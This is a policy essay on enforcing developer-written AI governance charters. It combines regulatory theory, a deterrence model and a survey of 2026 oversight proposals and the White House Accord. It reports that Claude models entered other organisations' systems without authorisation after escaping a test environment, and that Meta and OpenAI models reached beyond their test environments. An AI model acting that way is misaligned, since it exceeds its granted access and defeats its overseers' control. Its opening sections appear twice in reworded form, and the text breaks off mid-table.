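# Can an outside body enforce an AI governance charter that the developers help write and amend?

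## What a developer-written charter is, and when outside enforcement can work

An AI governance charter is a written set of safety and governance rules that one or more AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models) have agreed to follow. Suppose a developer bound by a charter has finished a new model, and the model scores above the charter's threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the charter, the developer must now run further safety tests before releasing the model, and those will take two months. A rival is about to release a comparable model, and some of the developer's own staff think the first test overstated the danger. The developer can wait, release the model anyway, or try to get the charter changed.

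Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, sketched a similar case, in which an industry body could suspend the model and fine the company for releasing it early. Such a body is an enforcer, meaning that it is outside the developer and decides whether the developer broke the charter and what the consequences are.

People who know enough to judge a developer often depend on it for access, pay or appointment. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) found this problem within OpenAI. Under the company's rules at the time, one team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass up to the company's leadership and board. The board could overrule the chief executive, but he chose the group's members after consulting the board, so the board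 had to check him using information from people he had appointed. An outside enforcer starts in a weaker position than that board did, because the developer holds the test results and logs and employs the staff who can interpret them.

The self-interest problem is that developers who write or amend a charter gain from making its rules lax for themselves or expensive for their rivals. They can set a threshold just above what their next model will score, or add a testing requirement that a company with a thousand engineers can meet but a company with thirty cannot. Thomas thinks the danger to rivals is smaller in AI than among small brokerage firms, because computing for a leading-edge model already costs billions of dollars and compliance adds little to that. This is a fair point about the cost of entry, but it doesn't cover a rule that requires a test only one company has built.

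### Why developers have a hand in the rules

Excluding developers from drafting would remove the self-interest problem, but outsiders know too little to draft a charter alone. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their advice to governments on several stated assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for those practices. This last assumption matters most for charters because it suggests a division of labour in which the company drafts the charter and someone else decides whether it is good enough.

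Evidence from older industries gives some support to the claim about expertise. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, compared company and government inspections at the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters normally sent three inspectors twice a year, without warning, for more than a week at a time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew the date in advance. An American executive in the same industry told Braithwaite that staff had instructions to answer only what government inspectors asked, whereas the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything. This evidence comes from interviews in one industry, and Braithwaite found such inspection groups at the more reputable companies. He concluded only that companies may be more capable than governments of policing their business, but are not necessarily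 more willing.

Rules about AI also go out of date fast. Thomas notes that a framework fitted to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4. One solution is to write broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe, instead of exact tests. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards specific rules over time. They accept that principles cost more to enforce. An example from accounting in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) shows why enforcement can be difficult. Where the law requires only "true and fair" accounts, a company on trial can easily find eminent accountants to defend what it did. An AI developer accused of breaching a duty to "act responsibly" could presumably find eminent machine-learning researchers to do the same.

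Where no law compels a developer to sign a charter, someone has to persuade it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a common standards authority without government oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and a private body has no power of its own to make Meta join. The need for consent limits how severe a charter's terms can be, since terms that would deter a breach may also keep a developer from signing.

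### From self-regulation to a state regulator

At one end of the range, developers write the rules, check their own compliance and decide what to do about a breach. Safety frameworks, in which developers publish which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold, belong here when they are not backed by law. So do the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them in December 2026 as the major AI companies gathered in London, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles but none formally signed them, and that the principles contain no reporting duty or means of enforcement. At the other end of the range, a state agency writes the rules, inspects the companies and punishes those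 that break them.

Braithwaite proposed a middle course, enforced self-regulation, in his 1982 article and developed it in the later book with Ayres. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or returns them as too weak. The company pays for an internal inspection group, and government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. If management overrules the group, the group's director commits a crime by not telling the agency. The self-regulation is "enforced" both because the state requires it and because the law punishes breaches of the approved rules, even though the company wrote them.

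Parts of this scheme already existed. Airlines wrote the operating procedures for each new route, and aviation authorities ratified them and punished violations. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the company's plan, which the Labor Department had approved. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking privately written, publicly ratified rules. They also could not point to a complete scheme in which companies had to police their own rules internally and the state punished violations, so their evidence is weaker for the whole scheme than for its parts.

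Ayres and Braithwaite also concede a weakness, which is a form of the self-interest problem. Company lawyers would study the draft rules more closely than any official would, and would slip in provisions whose full effect the agency missed. Ayres and Braithwaite admit they have no satisfactory answer. They suspect that short rules for one company leave no more room for evasion than long rules for everybody, but they leave that to be tested in practice.

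Enforced self-regulation deals with one company at a time. A charter common to several developers comes closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite call coregulation, in which an industry association regulates its members and the government oversees or ratifies what it does. Coregulation usually works through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. An SRO is supervised if a government agency can review, change or overturn its rules and penalties, as with FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Thomas wants a supervised SRO for AI, and says that existing industry coordination lacks the statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that such a body would need. A common charter does lose the speed of the company-by-company scheme, because one firm can agree on a new rule sooner than an industry can.

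Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the state's options as a pyramid. Self-regulation is at the base, and enforced self-regulation is above it. Next comes direct command where officials may choose whether to punish violations, and at the top is direct command where they must. They argue that a government visibly ready to move up the pyramid gives companies a reason to make the lower levels work, so ruling out escalation makes self-regulation less likely to succeed. If they are right, a purely voluntary charter is weak partly because there is no stronger regulation to turn to if it fails, however well it is drafted.

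### A simple model of compliance

When would the developer with the finished model actually wait? The calculation below is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it builds on the economics of deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article, treated an offence as an ordinary choice: a person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the gain from an offence, c for the chance of conviction and f for the money value of the punishment. The offender's expected utility is then

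c × U(Y − f) + (1 − c) × U(Y),

where U turns money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − c × f, the gain less the punishment weighted by its chance.

A charter calls for two changes. An enforcer may learn of a breach and do nothing, so Becker's single probability splits in two. And a thief cannot rewrite the law of theft, whereas a developer may be able to rewrite the charter, which gives it another way out. The quantities are then:

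- G, the gain from departing from the rule;
- p, the chance that the enforcer learns of the departure;
- e, the chance that the enforcer acts once it knows;
- S, the loss that the enforcer imposes when it acts;
- A, the cost of amending the rule instead.

Breaching the rule brings the developer G − (p × e × S). Amending it brings G − A. Waiting brings nothing extra, so the developer complies only if

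G < p × e × S and G < A.

Suppose G = $500 million, p = 0.5, e = 0.4 and S = $1 billion, and nobody can amend the charter. The enforcer learns of half of all breaches and acts on 40% of those, so it punishes one breach in five. The expected loss is $200 million, which is less than G, so the developer breaches. If S rises to $5 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, which is more than G, so the developer waits. But if the developer can amend the charter at a cost of $20 million in negotiation and bad publicity, it does so and releases the model without breaking any rule, and the $5 billion penalty doesn't apply.

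| Case | Expected loss from a breach | Net gain from breaching | Net gain from amending | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, no amendment possible | $200m | $300m | n/a | Breaches |
| p raised to 1, no amendment possible | $400m | $100m | n/a | Breaches |
| S raised to $5bn, no amendment possible | $1bn | −$500m | n/a | Complies |
| S at $5bn, A = $20m | $1bn | −$500m | $480m | Amends |

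In the second row, the enforcer detects every violation but acts on only two in five, so the average loss it imposes is too small to deter this developer.

The arithmetic treats the quantities as independent, but in practice they affect each other. Ayres and Braithwaite describe agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence, for example by taking a television station off the air. The sanction is so drastic that the agency can rarely use it, and companies know this. Raising S can therefore lower e. If the fivefold rise in the penalty cut e from 0.4 to 0.08, the expected loss would return to $200 million and the developer would go back to breaching.

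Tightening a standard can also, past some point, worsen an industry's overall performance, according to a proof by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that Braithwaite cites. As the standard tightens, the cost of complying rises while the expected cost of violating it stays about the same, so more companies violate it. A charter with demanding thresholds and a weak enforcer could therefore do worse than a less demanding one.

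The illustration also assumes that companies are indifferent to risk, so doubling the penalty deters them exactly as much as doubling the chance of incurring it. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment, and he shows that if they are right, offenders like risk. I know of no reason to rule out that companies in a race do too.

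## What a developer-written charter is, and when outside enforcement can work

An AI governance charter is a written set of safety and governance rules that one or more AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models) have agreed to follow. Suppose a developer with such a charter has finished a new model, and the model scores above the charter's threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the charter, the model must now wait for another round of safety tests, which will take two months. A rival is about to release a comparable model, and some of the developer's own staff think the first test overstated the danger. The developer can wait, release the model anyway, or try to get the charter changed.

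Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, sketched a similar case in which an industry body could suspend the model and fine the company for releasing it early. Such a body is an enforcer because it is outside the developer and decides whether the developer broke the charter and what the consequences are.

People who know enough to judge a developer often depend on it for access, pay or appointment. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this problem within OpenAI. Under the company's rules at the time, one team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass up to the company's leadership and board. The board could overrule the chief executive, but he chose the group's members after consulting the board, so the board had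 to check him with information from people he had appointed. An outside enforcer starts from a worse position than that board did, because the test results, the logs and the staff who can interpret them are all inside the developer.

The self-interest problem is that developers who write or amend a charter gain from making its rules lax for themselves or burdensome for their rivals. They can set a threshold just above what their next model will score, or add a testing requirement that a company with a thousand engineers can meet but one with thirty cannot. Thomas thinks the danger to rivals is smaller in AI than among small brokerage firms, because a leading-edge model already costs billions of dollars in computing, and compliance adds little to that. This is a fair point about the cost of entry, but it doesn't cover a rule that requires a test only one company has built.

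### Why developers have a hand in the rules

Excluding developers from the drafting would ease the self-interest problem, but outsiders know too little to draft a charter alone. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their advice to governments on several stated assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. This last assumption matters most for charters because it suggests a division of labour in which the company drafts and someone else decides whether the draft is good enough.

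Evidence from an older industry, pharmaceuticals, gives the claim about expertise some support. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) compared company and government inspections at the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters normally sent three inspectors twice a year, without warning, for more than a week at a time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew of the visit in advance. An American executive in the same industry told Braithwaite that staff were told to answer only what government inspectors asked, whereas the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything. This is interview evidence from one industry, and Braithwaite found such inspection groups at the more reputable companies. He concluded only that companies may be more capable than governments of policing their business, but are not necessarily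 more willing.

Rules about AI also go out of date fast. Thomas notes that a framework fitted to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4. Drafters can allow for this by writing broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe, instead of exact tests. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards specific rules over time, though they accept that principles cost more to enforce. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, give an example of the difficulty from accounting. Where the law requires only "true and fair" accounts, a company on trial can easily find eminent accountants to defend what it did. If a charter required only that developers "act responsibly", a developer accused of breaching it could presumably find eminent machine-learning researchers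 to defend it too.

An outside body also needs developers' consent where no law compels them to join. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a common standards authority without government oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and a private body has no power of its own to make Meta join. The need for consent limits how severe the terms can be, since terms that would deter a breach may also keep a developer from signing.

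### From self-regulation to a state regulator

At one end of the range, developers write the rules, check themselves and decide what to do about a lapse. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Frameworks not backed by law belong at this end, as do the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the principles in December 2026 as the major AI companies gathered in London, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) adds that the companies helped draft the principles, that none formally signed them, and that they contain no reporting duty and no means of enforcement. At the other end, a state agency writes the rules, inspects the companies and punishes them.

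Braithwaite proposed a middle course, called enforced self-regulation, in his 1982 article and developed it in the later book with Ayres. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or returns them as too weak. The company pays for an internal inspection group, and government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough. If management overrules the group, the group's director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The word "enforced" refers both to the state's requirement that the company regulate itself and to the state's legal power to punish breaches of the approved rules, even though the company wrote them.

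Parts of this scheme already existed. Airlines wrote the operating procedures for each new route, and aviation authorities ratified them and punished violations. American coal mines wrote their own plans for supporting the roof. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the roof plan, which the Labor Department had approved. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking privately written, publicly ratified rules. They also could not point to a complete scheme, in which the government punishes violations of company-written rules and requires companies to police those rules internally, so their evidence is stronger for the separate parts than for the full scheme.

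Ayres and Braithwaite also concede a weakness that is a form of the self-interest problem. Company lawyers would read the draft rules more closely than any official would, and would sneak in provisions whose full effect the agency missed. Ayres and Braithwaite admit they have no satisfactory answer. They suspect that simple rules for one company leave no more room for evasion than complex rules for everybody, but say experience will have to settle the question.

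Enforced self-regulation deals with one company at a time. A charter common to several developers comes closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite call coregulation, in which an industry association regulates its members and the government oversees or ratifies what it does. This is usually done through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members. An SRO is supervised if a government agency can review, change or overturn its rules and penalties, as with FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Thomas wants a supervised SRO for AI. He says that the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers already coordinate on risk, lacks the statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that would make it one. A common charter is slower to change than rules for a single company, because an industry takes longer to agree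 on a new rule than one firm does.

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the state's options as a pyramid. Self-regulation is at the base, enforced self-regulation is above it, and direct command is at the top, first with optional punishment and then with mandatory punishment. Companies have a reason to make the lower levels work when they can see that the government is ready to move up the pyramid, so self-regulation is less likely to succeed if the government has ruled that out. If they are right, a purely voluntary charter, however well drafted, is weak partly because there is no threat of stricter regulation.

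### A simple model of compliance

When would the developer with the finished model actually wait? The calculation below is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it builds on the economics of deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article, treated an offence as an ordinary choice: a person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the gain from an offence, c for the chance of conviction and f for the money value of the punishment. The offender's expected utility is then

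c × U(Y − f) + (1 − c) × U(Y),

where U turns money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − c × f, the gain less the punishment weighted by its chance.

A charter calls for two changes. An enforcer may learn of a breach and do nothing, so Becker's single probability splits in two. And a thief cannot rewrite the law of theft, whereas a developer may be able to rewrite the charter, which gives it another way out. The quantities are then:

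- G, the gain from departing from the rule;
- p, the chance that the enforcer learns of the departure;
- e, the chance that the enforcer acts once it knows;
- S, the loss that the enforcer imposes when it acts;
- A, the cost of amending the rule instead.

Breaching the rule brings the developer G − (p × e × S). Amending it brings G − A. Waiting brings nothing extra, so the developer complies only if

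G < p × e × S and G < A.

Suppose G = $500 million, p = 0.5, e = 0.4 and S = $1 billion, and nobody can amend the charter. The enforcer learns of half of all breaches and acts on two in five of those, so it punishes one breach in five. The expected loss is $200 million, which is less than G, so the developer breaches. If S rises to $5 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, which exceeds G, so the developer waits. But if the developer can amend the charter at a cost of $20 million in negotiation and bad press, it does so and releases the model without breaking any rule, and the $5 billion penalty doesn't apply.

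| Case | Expected loss from a breach | Net gain from breaching | Net gain from amending | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, no amendment possible | $200m | $300m | n/a | Breaches |
| p raised to 1, no amendment possible | $400m | $100m | n/a | Breaches |
| S raised to $5bn, no amendment possible | $1bn | −$500m | n/a | Complies |
| S at $5bn, A = $20m | $1bn | −$500m | $480m | Amends |

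In the second row, the enforcer detects every breach but acts on only two in five, so the average loss it imposes is still too small to deter this developer.

The arithmetic treats the quantities as independent, but in practice they affect each other. Ayres and Braithwaite describe agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence, for example by taking a television station off the air. The sanction is so drastic that the agency can hardly ever use it, so its threats lose credibility. Raising S can therefore lower e. If the fivefold rise in the penalty cut e from 0.4 to 0.08, the expected loss would return to $200 million and the developer would go back to breaching the charter.

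Tightening a standard past some point can also worsen overall performance, according to a proof by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that Braithwaite cites. Complying becomes much more expensive while the expected cost of violating the standard stays about the same, so more companies risk violating it. A charter with demanding thresholds and a weak enforcer could therefore do worse than a less demanding one.

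The illustration also assumes that developers are indifferent to risk, so that doubling the penalty deters them exactly as much as doubling the chance of incurring it. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment, which he shows would imply that offenders like risk. Companies in a race may well like risk too, in which case very large penalties would deter them less than the table implies. S is also limited for the gravest harms. Thomas argues that developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they know they could not pay for it, and he wants checks that take effect before release. On that view, it matters both whether and when the enforcer learns of a breach.

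A charter's drafters also can't simply make A enormous, because rules about AI go out of date quickly, and a restriction that blocks a convenient amendment may also block a necessary one.

G depends mostly on the market, but a charter's design can change the other four quantities. The sections below cover how amendment rules affect A, how access to information affects p, how the referee's appointment and pay affect e, and how penalties and the law behind them affect S.

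## The charters and enforcement bodies proposed in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up federal reviews of the most advanced AI systems before their release. Officials could spend up to a month vetting a system for national-security risks, but only if the developer agreed (Newsday, 2026). The government's other interventions around that time were stricter. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reports that new export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and that OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that the government's actions were out of proportion to the safety problems it had found. Developers wanted a reviewer with predictable demands, and within weeks some of them were helping to design one.

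### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for the United States to set up a standards body for frontier (the most capable) models. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now the laboratory's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The proposed body would be a self-regulatory organization under federal oversight, like FINRA, which regulates brokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because large-scale testing requires expensive staff and computing.

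The body would first choose benchmarks and the scores at which a model counts as "Frontier-class". A developer whose model reached those scores would become a Frontier Lab, whatever its country and whether its models were open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would stay outside the scheme. Frontier Labs would share new models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test what a model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and could look for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests related to national security.

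Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis thought this change could follow quickly, but he did not say who would decide whether the tests were effective. Developers could gain from delaying that decision, because they could skip the review without any stated penalty until it became compulsory.

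A 30-day review would also be too short for the developer in the opening example. Its charter calls for two more months of safety tests, so the review would end about halfway through them. Hassabis gives 30 days as an upper limit, so a developer that handed over its model a week before release could arguably claim to have complied.

At first the body would consult the labs when it wrote the tests, which it would update perhaps every quarter. Developers can train a model to do well on tests they know, so Hassabis wanted the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them from the labs. He proposed no similar protection for the rules. The body would set the thresholds, but the framework has no procedure for changing the length of the review or the make-up of the board, and it doesn't limit how many board seats developers may hold.

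Some of the framework is advice to labs, such as publishing technical descriptions of their models, vetting key staff and paying for safety research. Other parts would be far more intrusive, such as letting the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the risks became serious enough. Hassabis did not say who could call for a slowdown or what would happen to a lab that refused.

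In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say that a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable but that much of the design is missing. They ask whether it would have guaranteed access to models or depend on each lab's consent, and how it would handle secrets. They point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national-security asset, but they expect tests of frontier models to produce such findings quickly. With early access to every lab's models, the body would be a prime target for spies. They fear that it could turn into an offshoot of the intelligence agencies. But if it stayed away from sensitive capabilities, the United States might first learn of them from an adversary.

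They also doubt that a single certification can work for systems that change between tests. Hassabis asked labs to help fix critical vulnerabilities after release but did not say whether an updated model would need another review. They disagree with him more directly on funding. In their design, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

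### The Treasury-backed plan

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under the plan, an independent body would vet AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan, which the administration had not made public. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. The political conditions looked good, since the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had all praised Hassabis's proposal.

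The plan gave the financial industry a larger role than his did in setting safety standards, alongside the AI companies. Wall Street firms wanted to reduce the cybersecurity risks from AI, and the developers wanted consistent treatment. Banks could be a useful counterweight to developers because they stand to lose money if a model helps someone break into their systems. Their reason to press for strict rules on biological weapons is less obvious, and they are also customers of the companies they would help regulate.

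杨, in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, adds that it was unclear which evaluations the body would run, how it would be funded and what part the SEC would play in regulating AI companies. 杨 also describes the body as industry-funded, so industry funding was perhaps intended but not yet settled. The SEC's role matters more for enforcement. If the SEC could review and overturn the body's decisions, the body would be a supervised SRO. If the SEC only received reports, developers could weaken the rules without government approval.

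By late September the effort to create a federally supervised body had stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since the executives' objections may have reduced support for the draft. But the two accounts are not independent, because both writers drew on the same report in The Information. Neither names the Treasury, although the body they describe fits the Treasury's plan.

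Bessent himself sounded wary in September, when he told a House committee that the large labs must not gain "regulatory capture" because that would stop innovation, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. An industry-funded body could easily be accused of regulatory capture, and Bessent wanted to encourage the open-model developers who might feel excluded from it. He was not necessarily rejecting the plan he had helped to develop.

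李 writes that after the draft order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Congress was also moving slowly ahead of the November midterm elections.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information reported that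 the planned body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

李 gives a detailed second-hand account of its proposed work:

- supporting outside tests of models before developers deploy them;
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditing organisations and individual auditors.

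The work on existing commitments comes closest to writing a charter. An outsider learns little from a lab's promise to test for serious risks until someone specifies which tests, how often, and what result counts as a failure. The Authority could supply those details. The self-interest problem applies here too, because the companies designing the Authority also made the promises it would interpret.

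The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complex evaluations. They wanted the Authority to run tests in addition to CAISI's but had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If the Authority only certified other testers, it might see a developer's results second-hand or not at all, and so know less about a breach.

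People under discussion for the leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The group also considered Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano would bring unusual expertise, but unless he left that board, he would be advising on the oversight of a company he had ties to. The list was provisional, and the group had not yet formally approached everyone on it.

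The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, but its membership rules were still undecided. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the Authority would create a barrier for competitors who had no part in writing its standards. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

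This criticism has some force because the planners borrowed the industry body from FINRA's model but not the SEC, so an excluded rival would have no government supervisor to hear its complaint. They also didn't publish any enforcement powers, according to Stan. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing safety group, raised a different objection, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

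The Authority has probably not opened yet. In October, an aggregator page said it had already launched, but no established outlet is known to have confirmed this. The Information reported that the companies were aiming for the end of 2026 or early 2027. PYMNTS' late-November summary of Tam's *United States*, an overview of American rules for frontier AI, includes the White House's voluntary agreement with developers but not the Authority. The omission is weak evidence, but it is more consistent with the companies' timetable than with an October launch.

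### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed that voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Zuckerberg and Huang therefore signed the Accord after opposing a new federal body. It asked much less of them, since each company keeps control of its own arrangements. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

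1. The company runs internal controls during training and deployment. These monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
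3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The language on hacking follows incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

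The words "as intended" limit what the external audit can show, because the company decides what its controls are for. A company with undemanding controls could pass if those controls worked perfectly. An auditor would need a common standard to find the controls themselves inadequate. The signatories would set that standard too, since they agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices.

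The National Law Review found that the Accord has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance, no requirement to publish the audits, and no qualifications or independence test for auditors. The certification scheme planned for the Standards Authority could fill part of this gap, although nobody has announced a link between the scheme and the Accord. For now, the auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board, and the Accord does not specify how that committee must respond to a serious problem. In the developer's dispute over its finished model, the auditor could tell the board that the company had ignored its own test result. The company would still decide whether to release the model, and no outside body would be responsible for ruling on that decision.

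Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A federal agency might still be able to act on a broken public promise under consumer-protection law, but the Accord doesn't assign that job to any agency. The signatories accepted that lawmakers or regulators might eventually have good reason to make the four layers compulsory, but they did not promise to support that.

On 3 December officials met the companies again, and the White House announced dates for some of the work. CNA (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce their plans for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls would follow by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee was looser, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by that date to review compliance.

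An auditor could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. This may do no harm, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. But if the auditor spent that month helping to draft the standards, it would later check the company's controls against standards it had helped to write. The dates also let outsiders easily check whether each company has hired an auditor and whether its committee has met. A company could do both and still give the auditor too little access to find anything. The announcement, as CNA reports it, included no consequence for missing a date.

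On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the force's creation, the report is due at the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline.

### The terms side by side

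Two other texts have international origins. In November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes it as a pledge to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not back it. The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December, and The National reports that the drafters did not design them to shape future regulation.

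The table compares the six arrangements. "Not stated" means the published text omits a point, and "not reported" means press accounts omit it. The largest gap is in how the rules can be amended. The body Hassabis proposed could update its tests and thresholds, but none of the arrangements has a known procedure for changing its other rules. As in the earlier calculation, even a body with strong powers to punish could fail if developers can easily change the rules.

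| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who may amend them | Who judges | Who pays | What the judge may see | What penalty follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body, consulting labs on the tests at first | The body, for tests and thresholds; other rules not stated | The body, with federal agencies on national security | Mostly industry | Models, up to 30 days before release; internal records not stated | Voluntary stage: not stated. Later: no US deployment without a pass |
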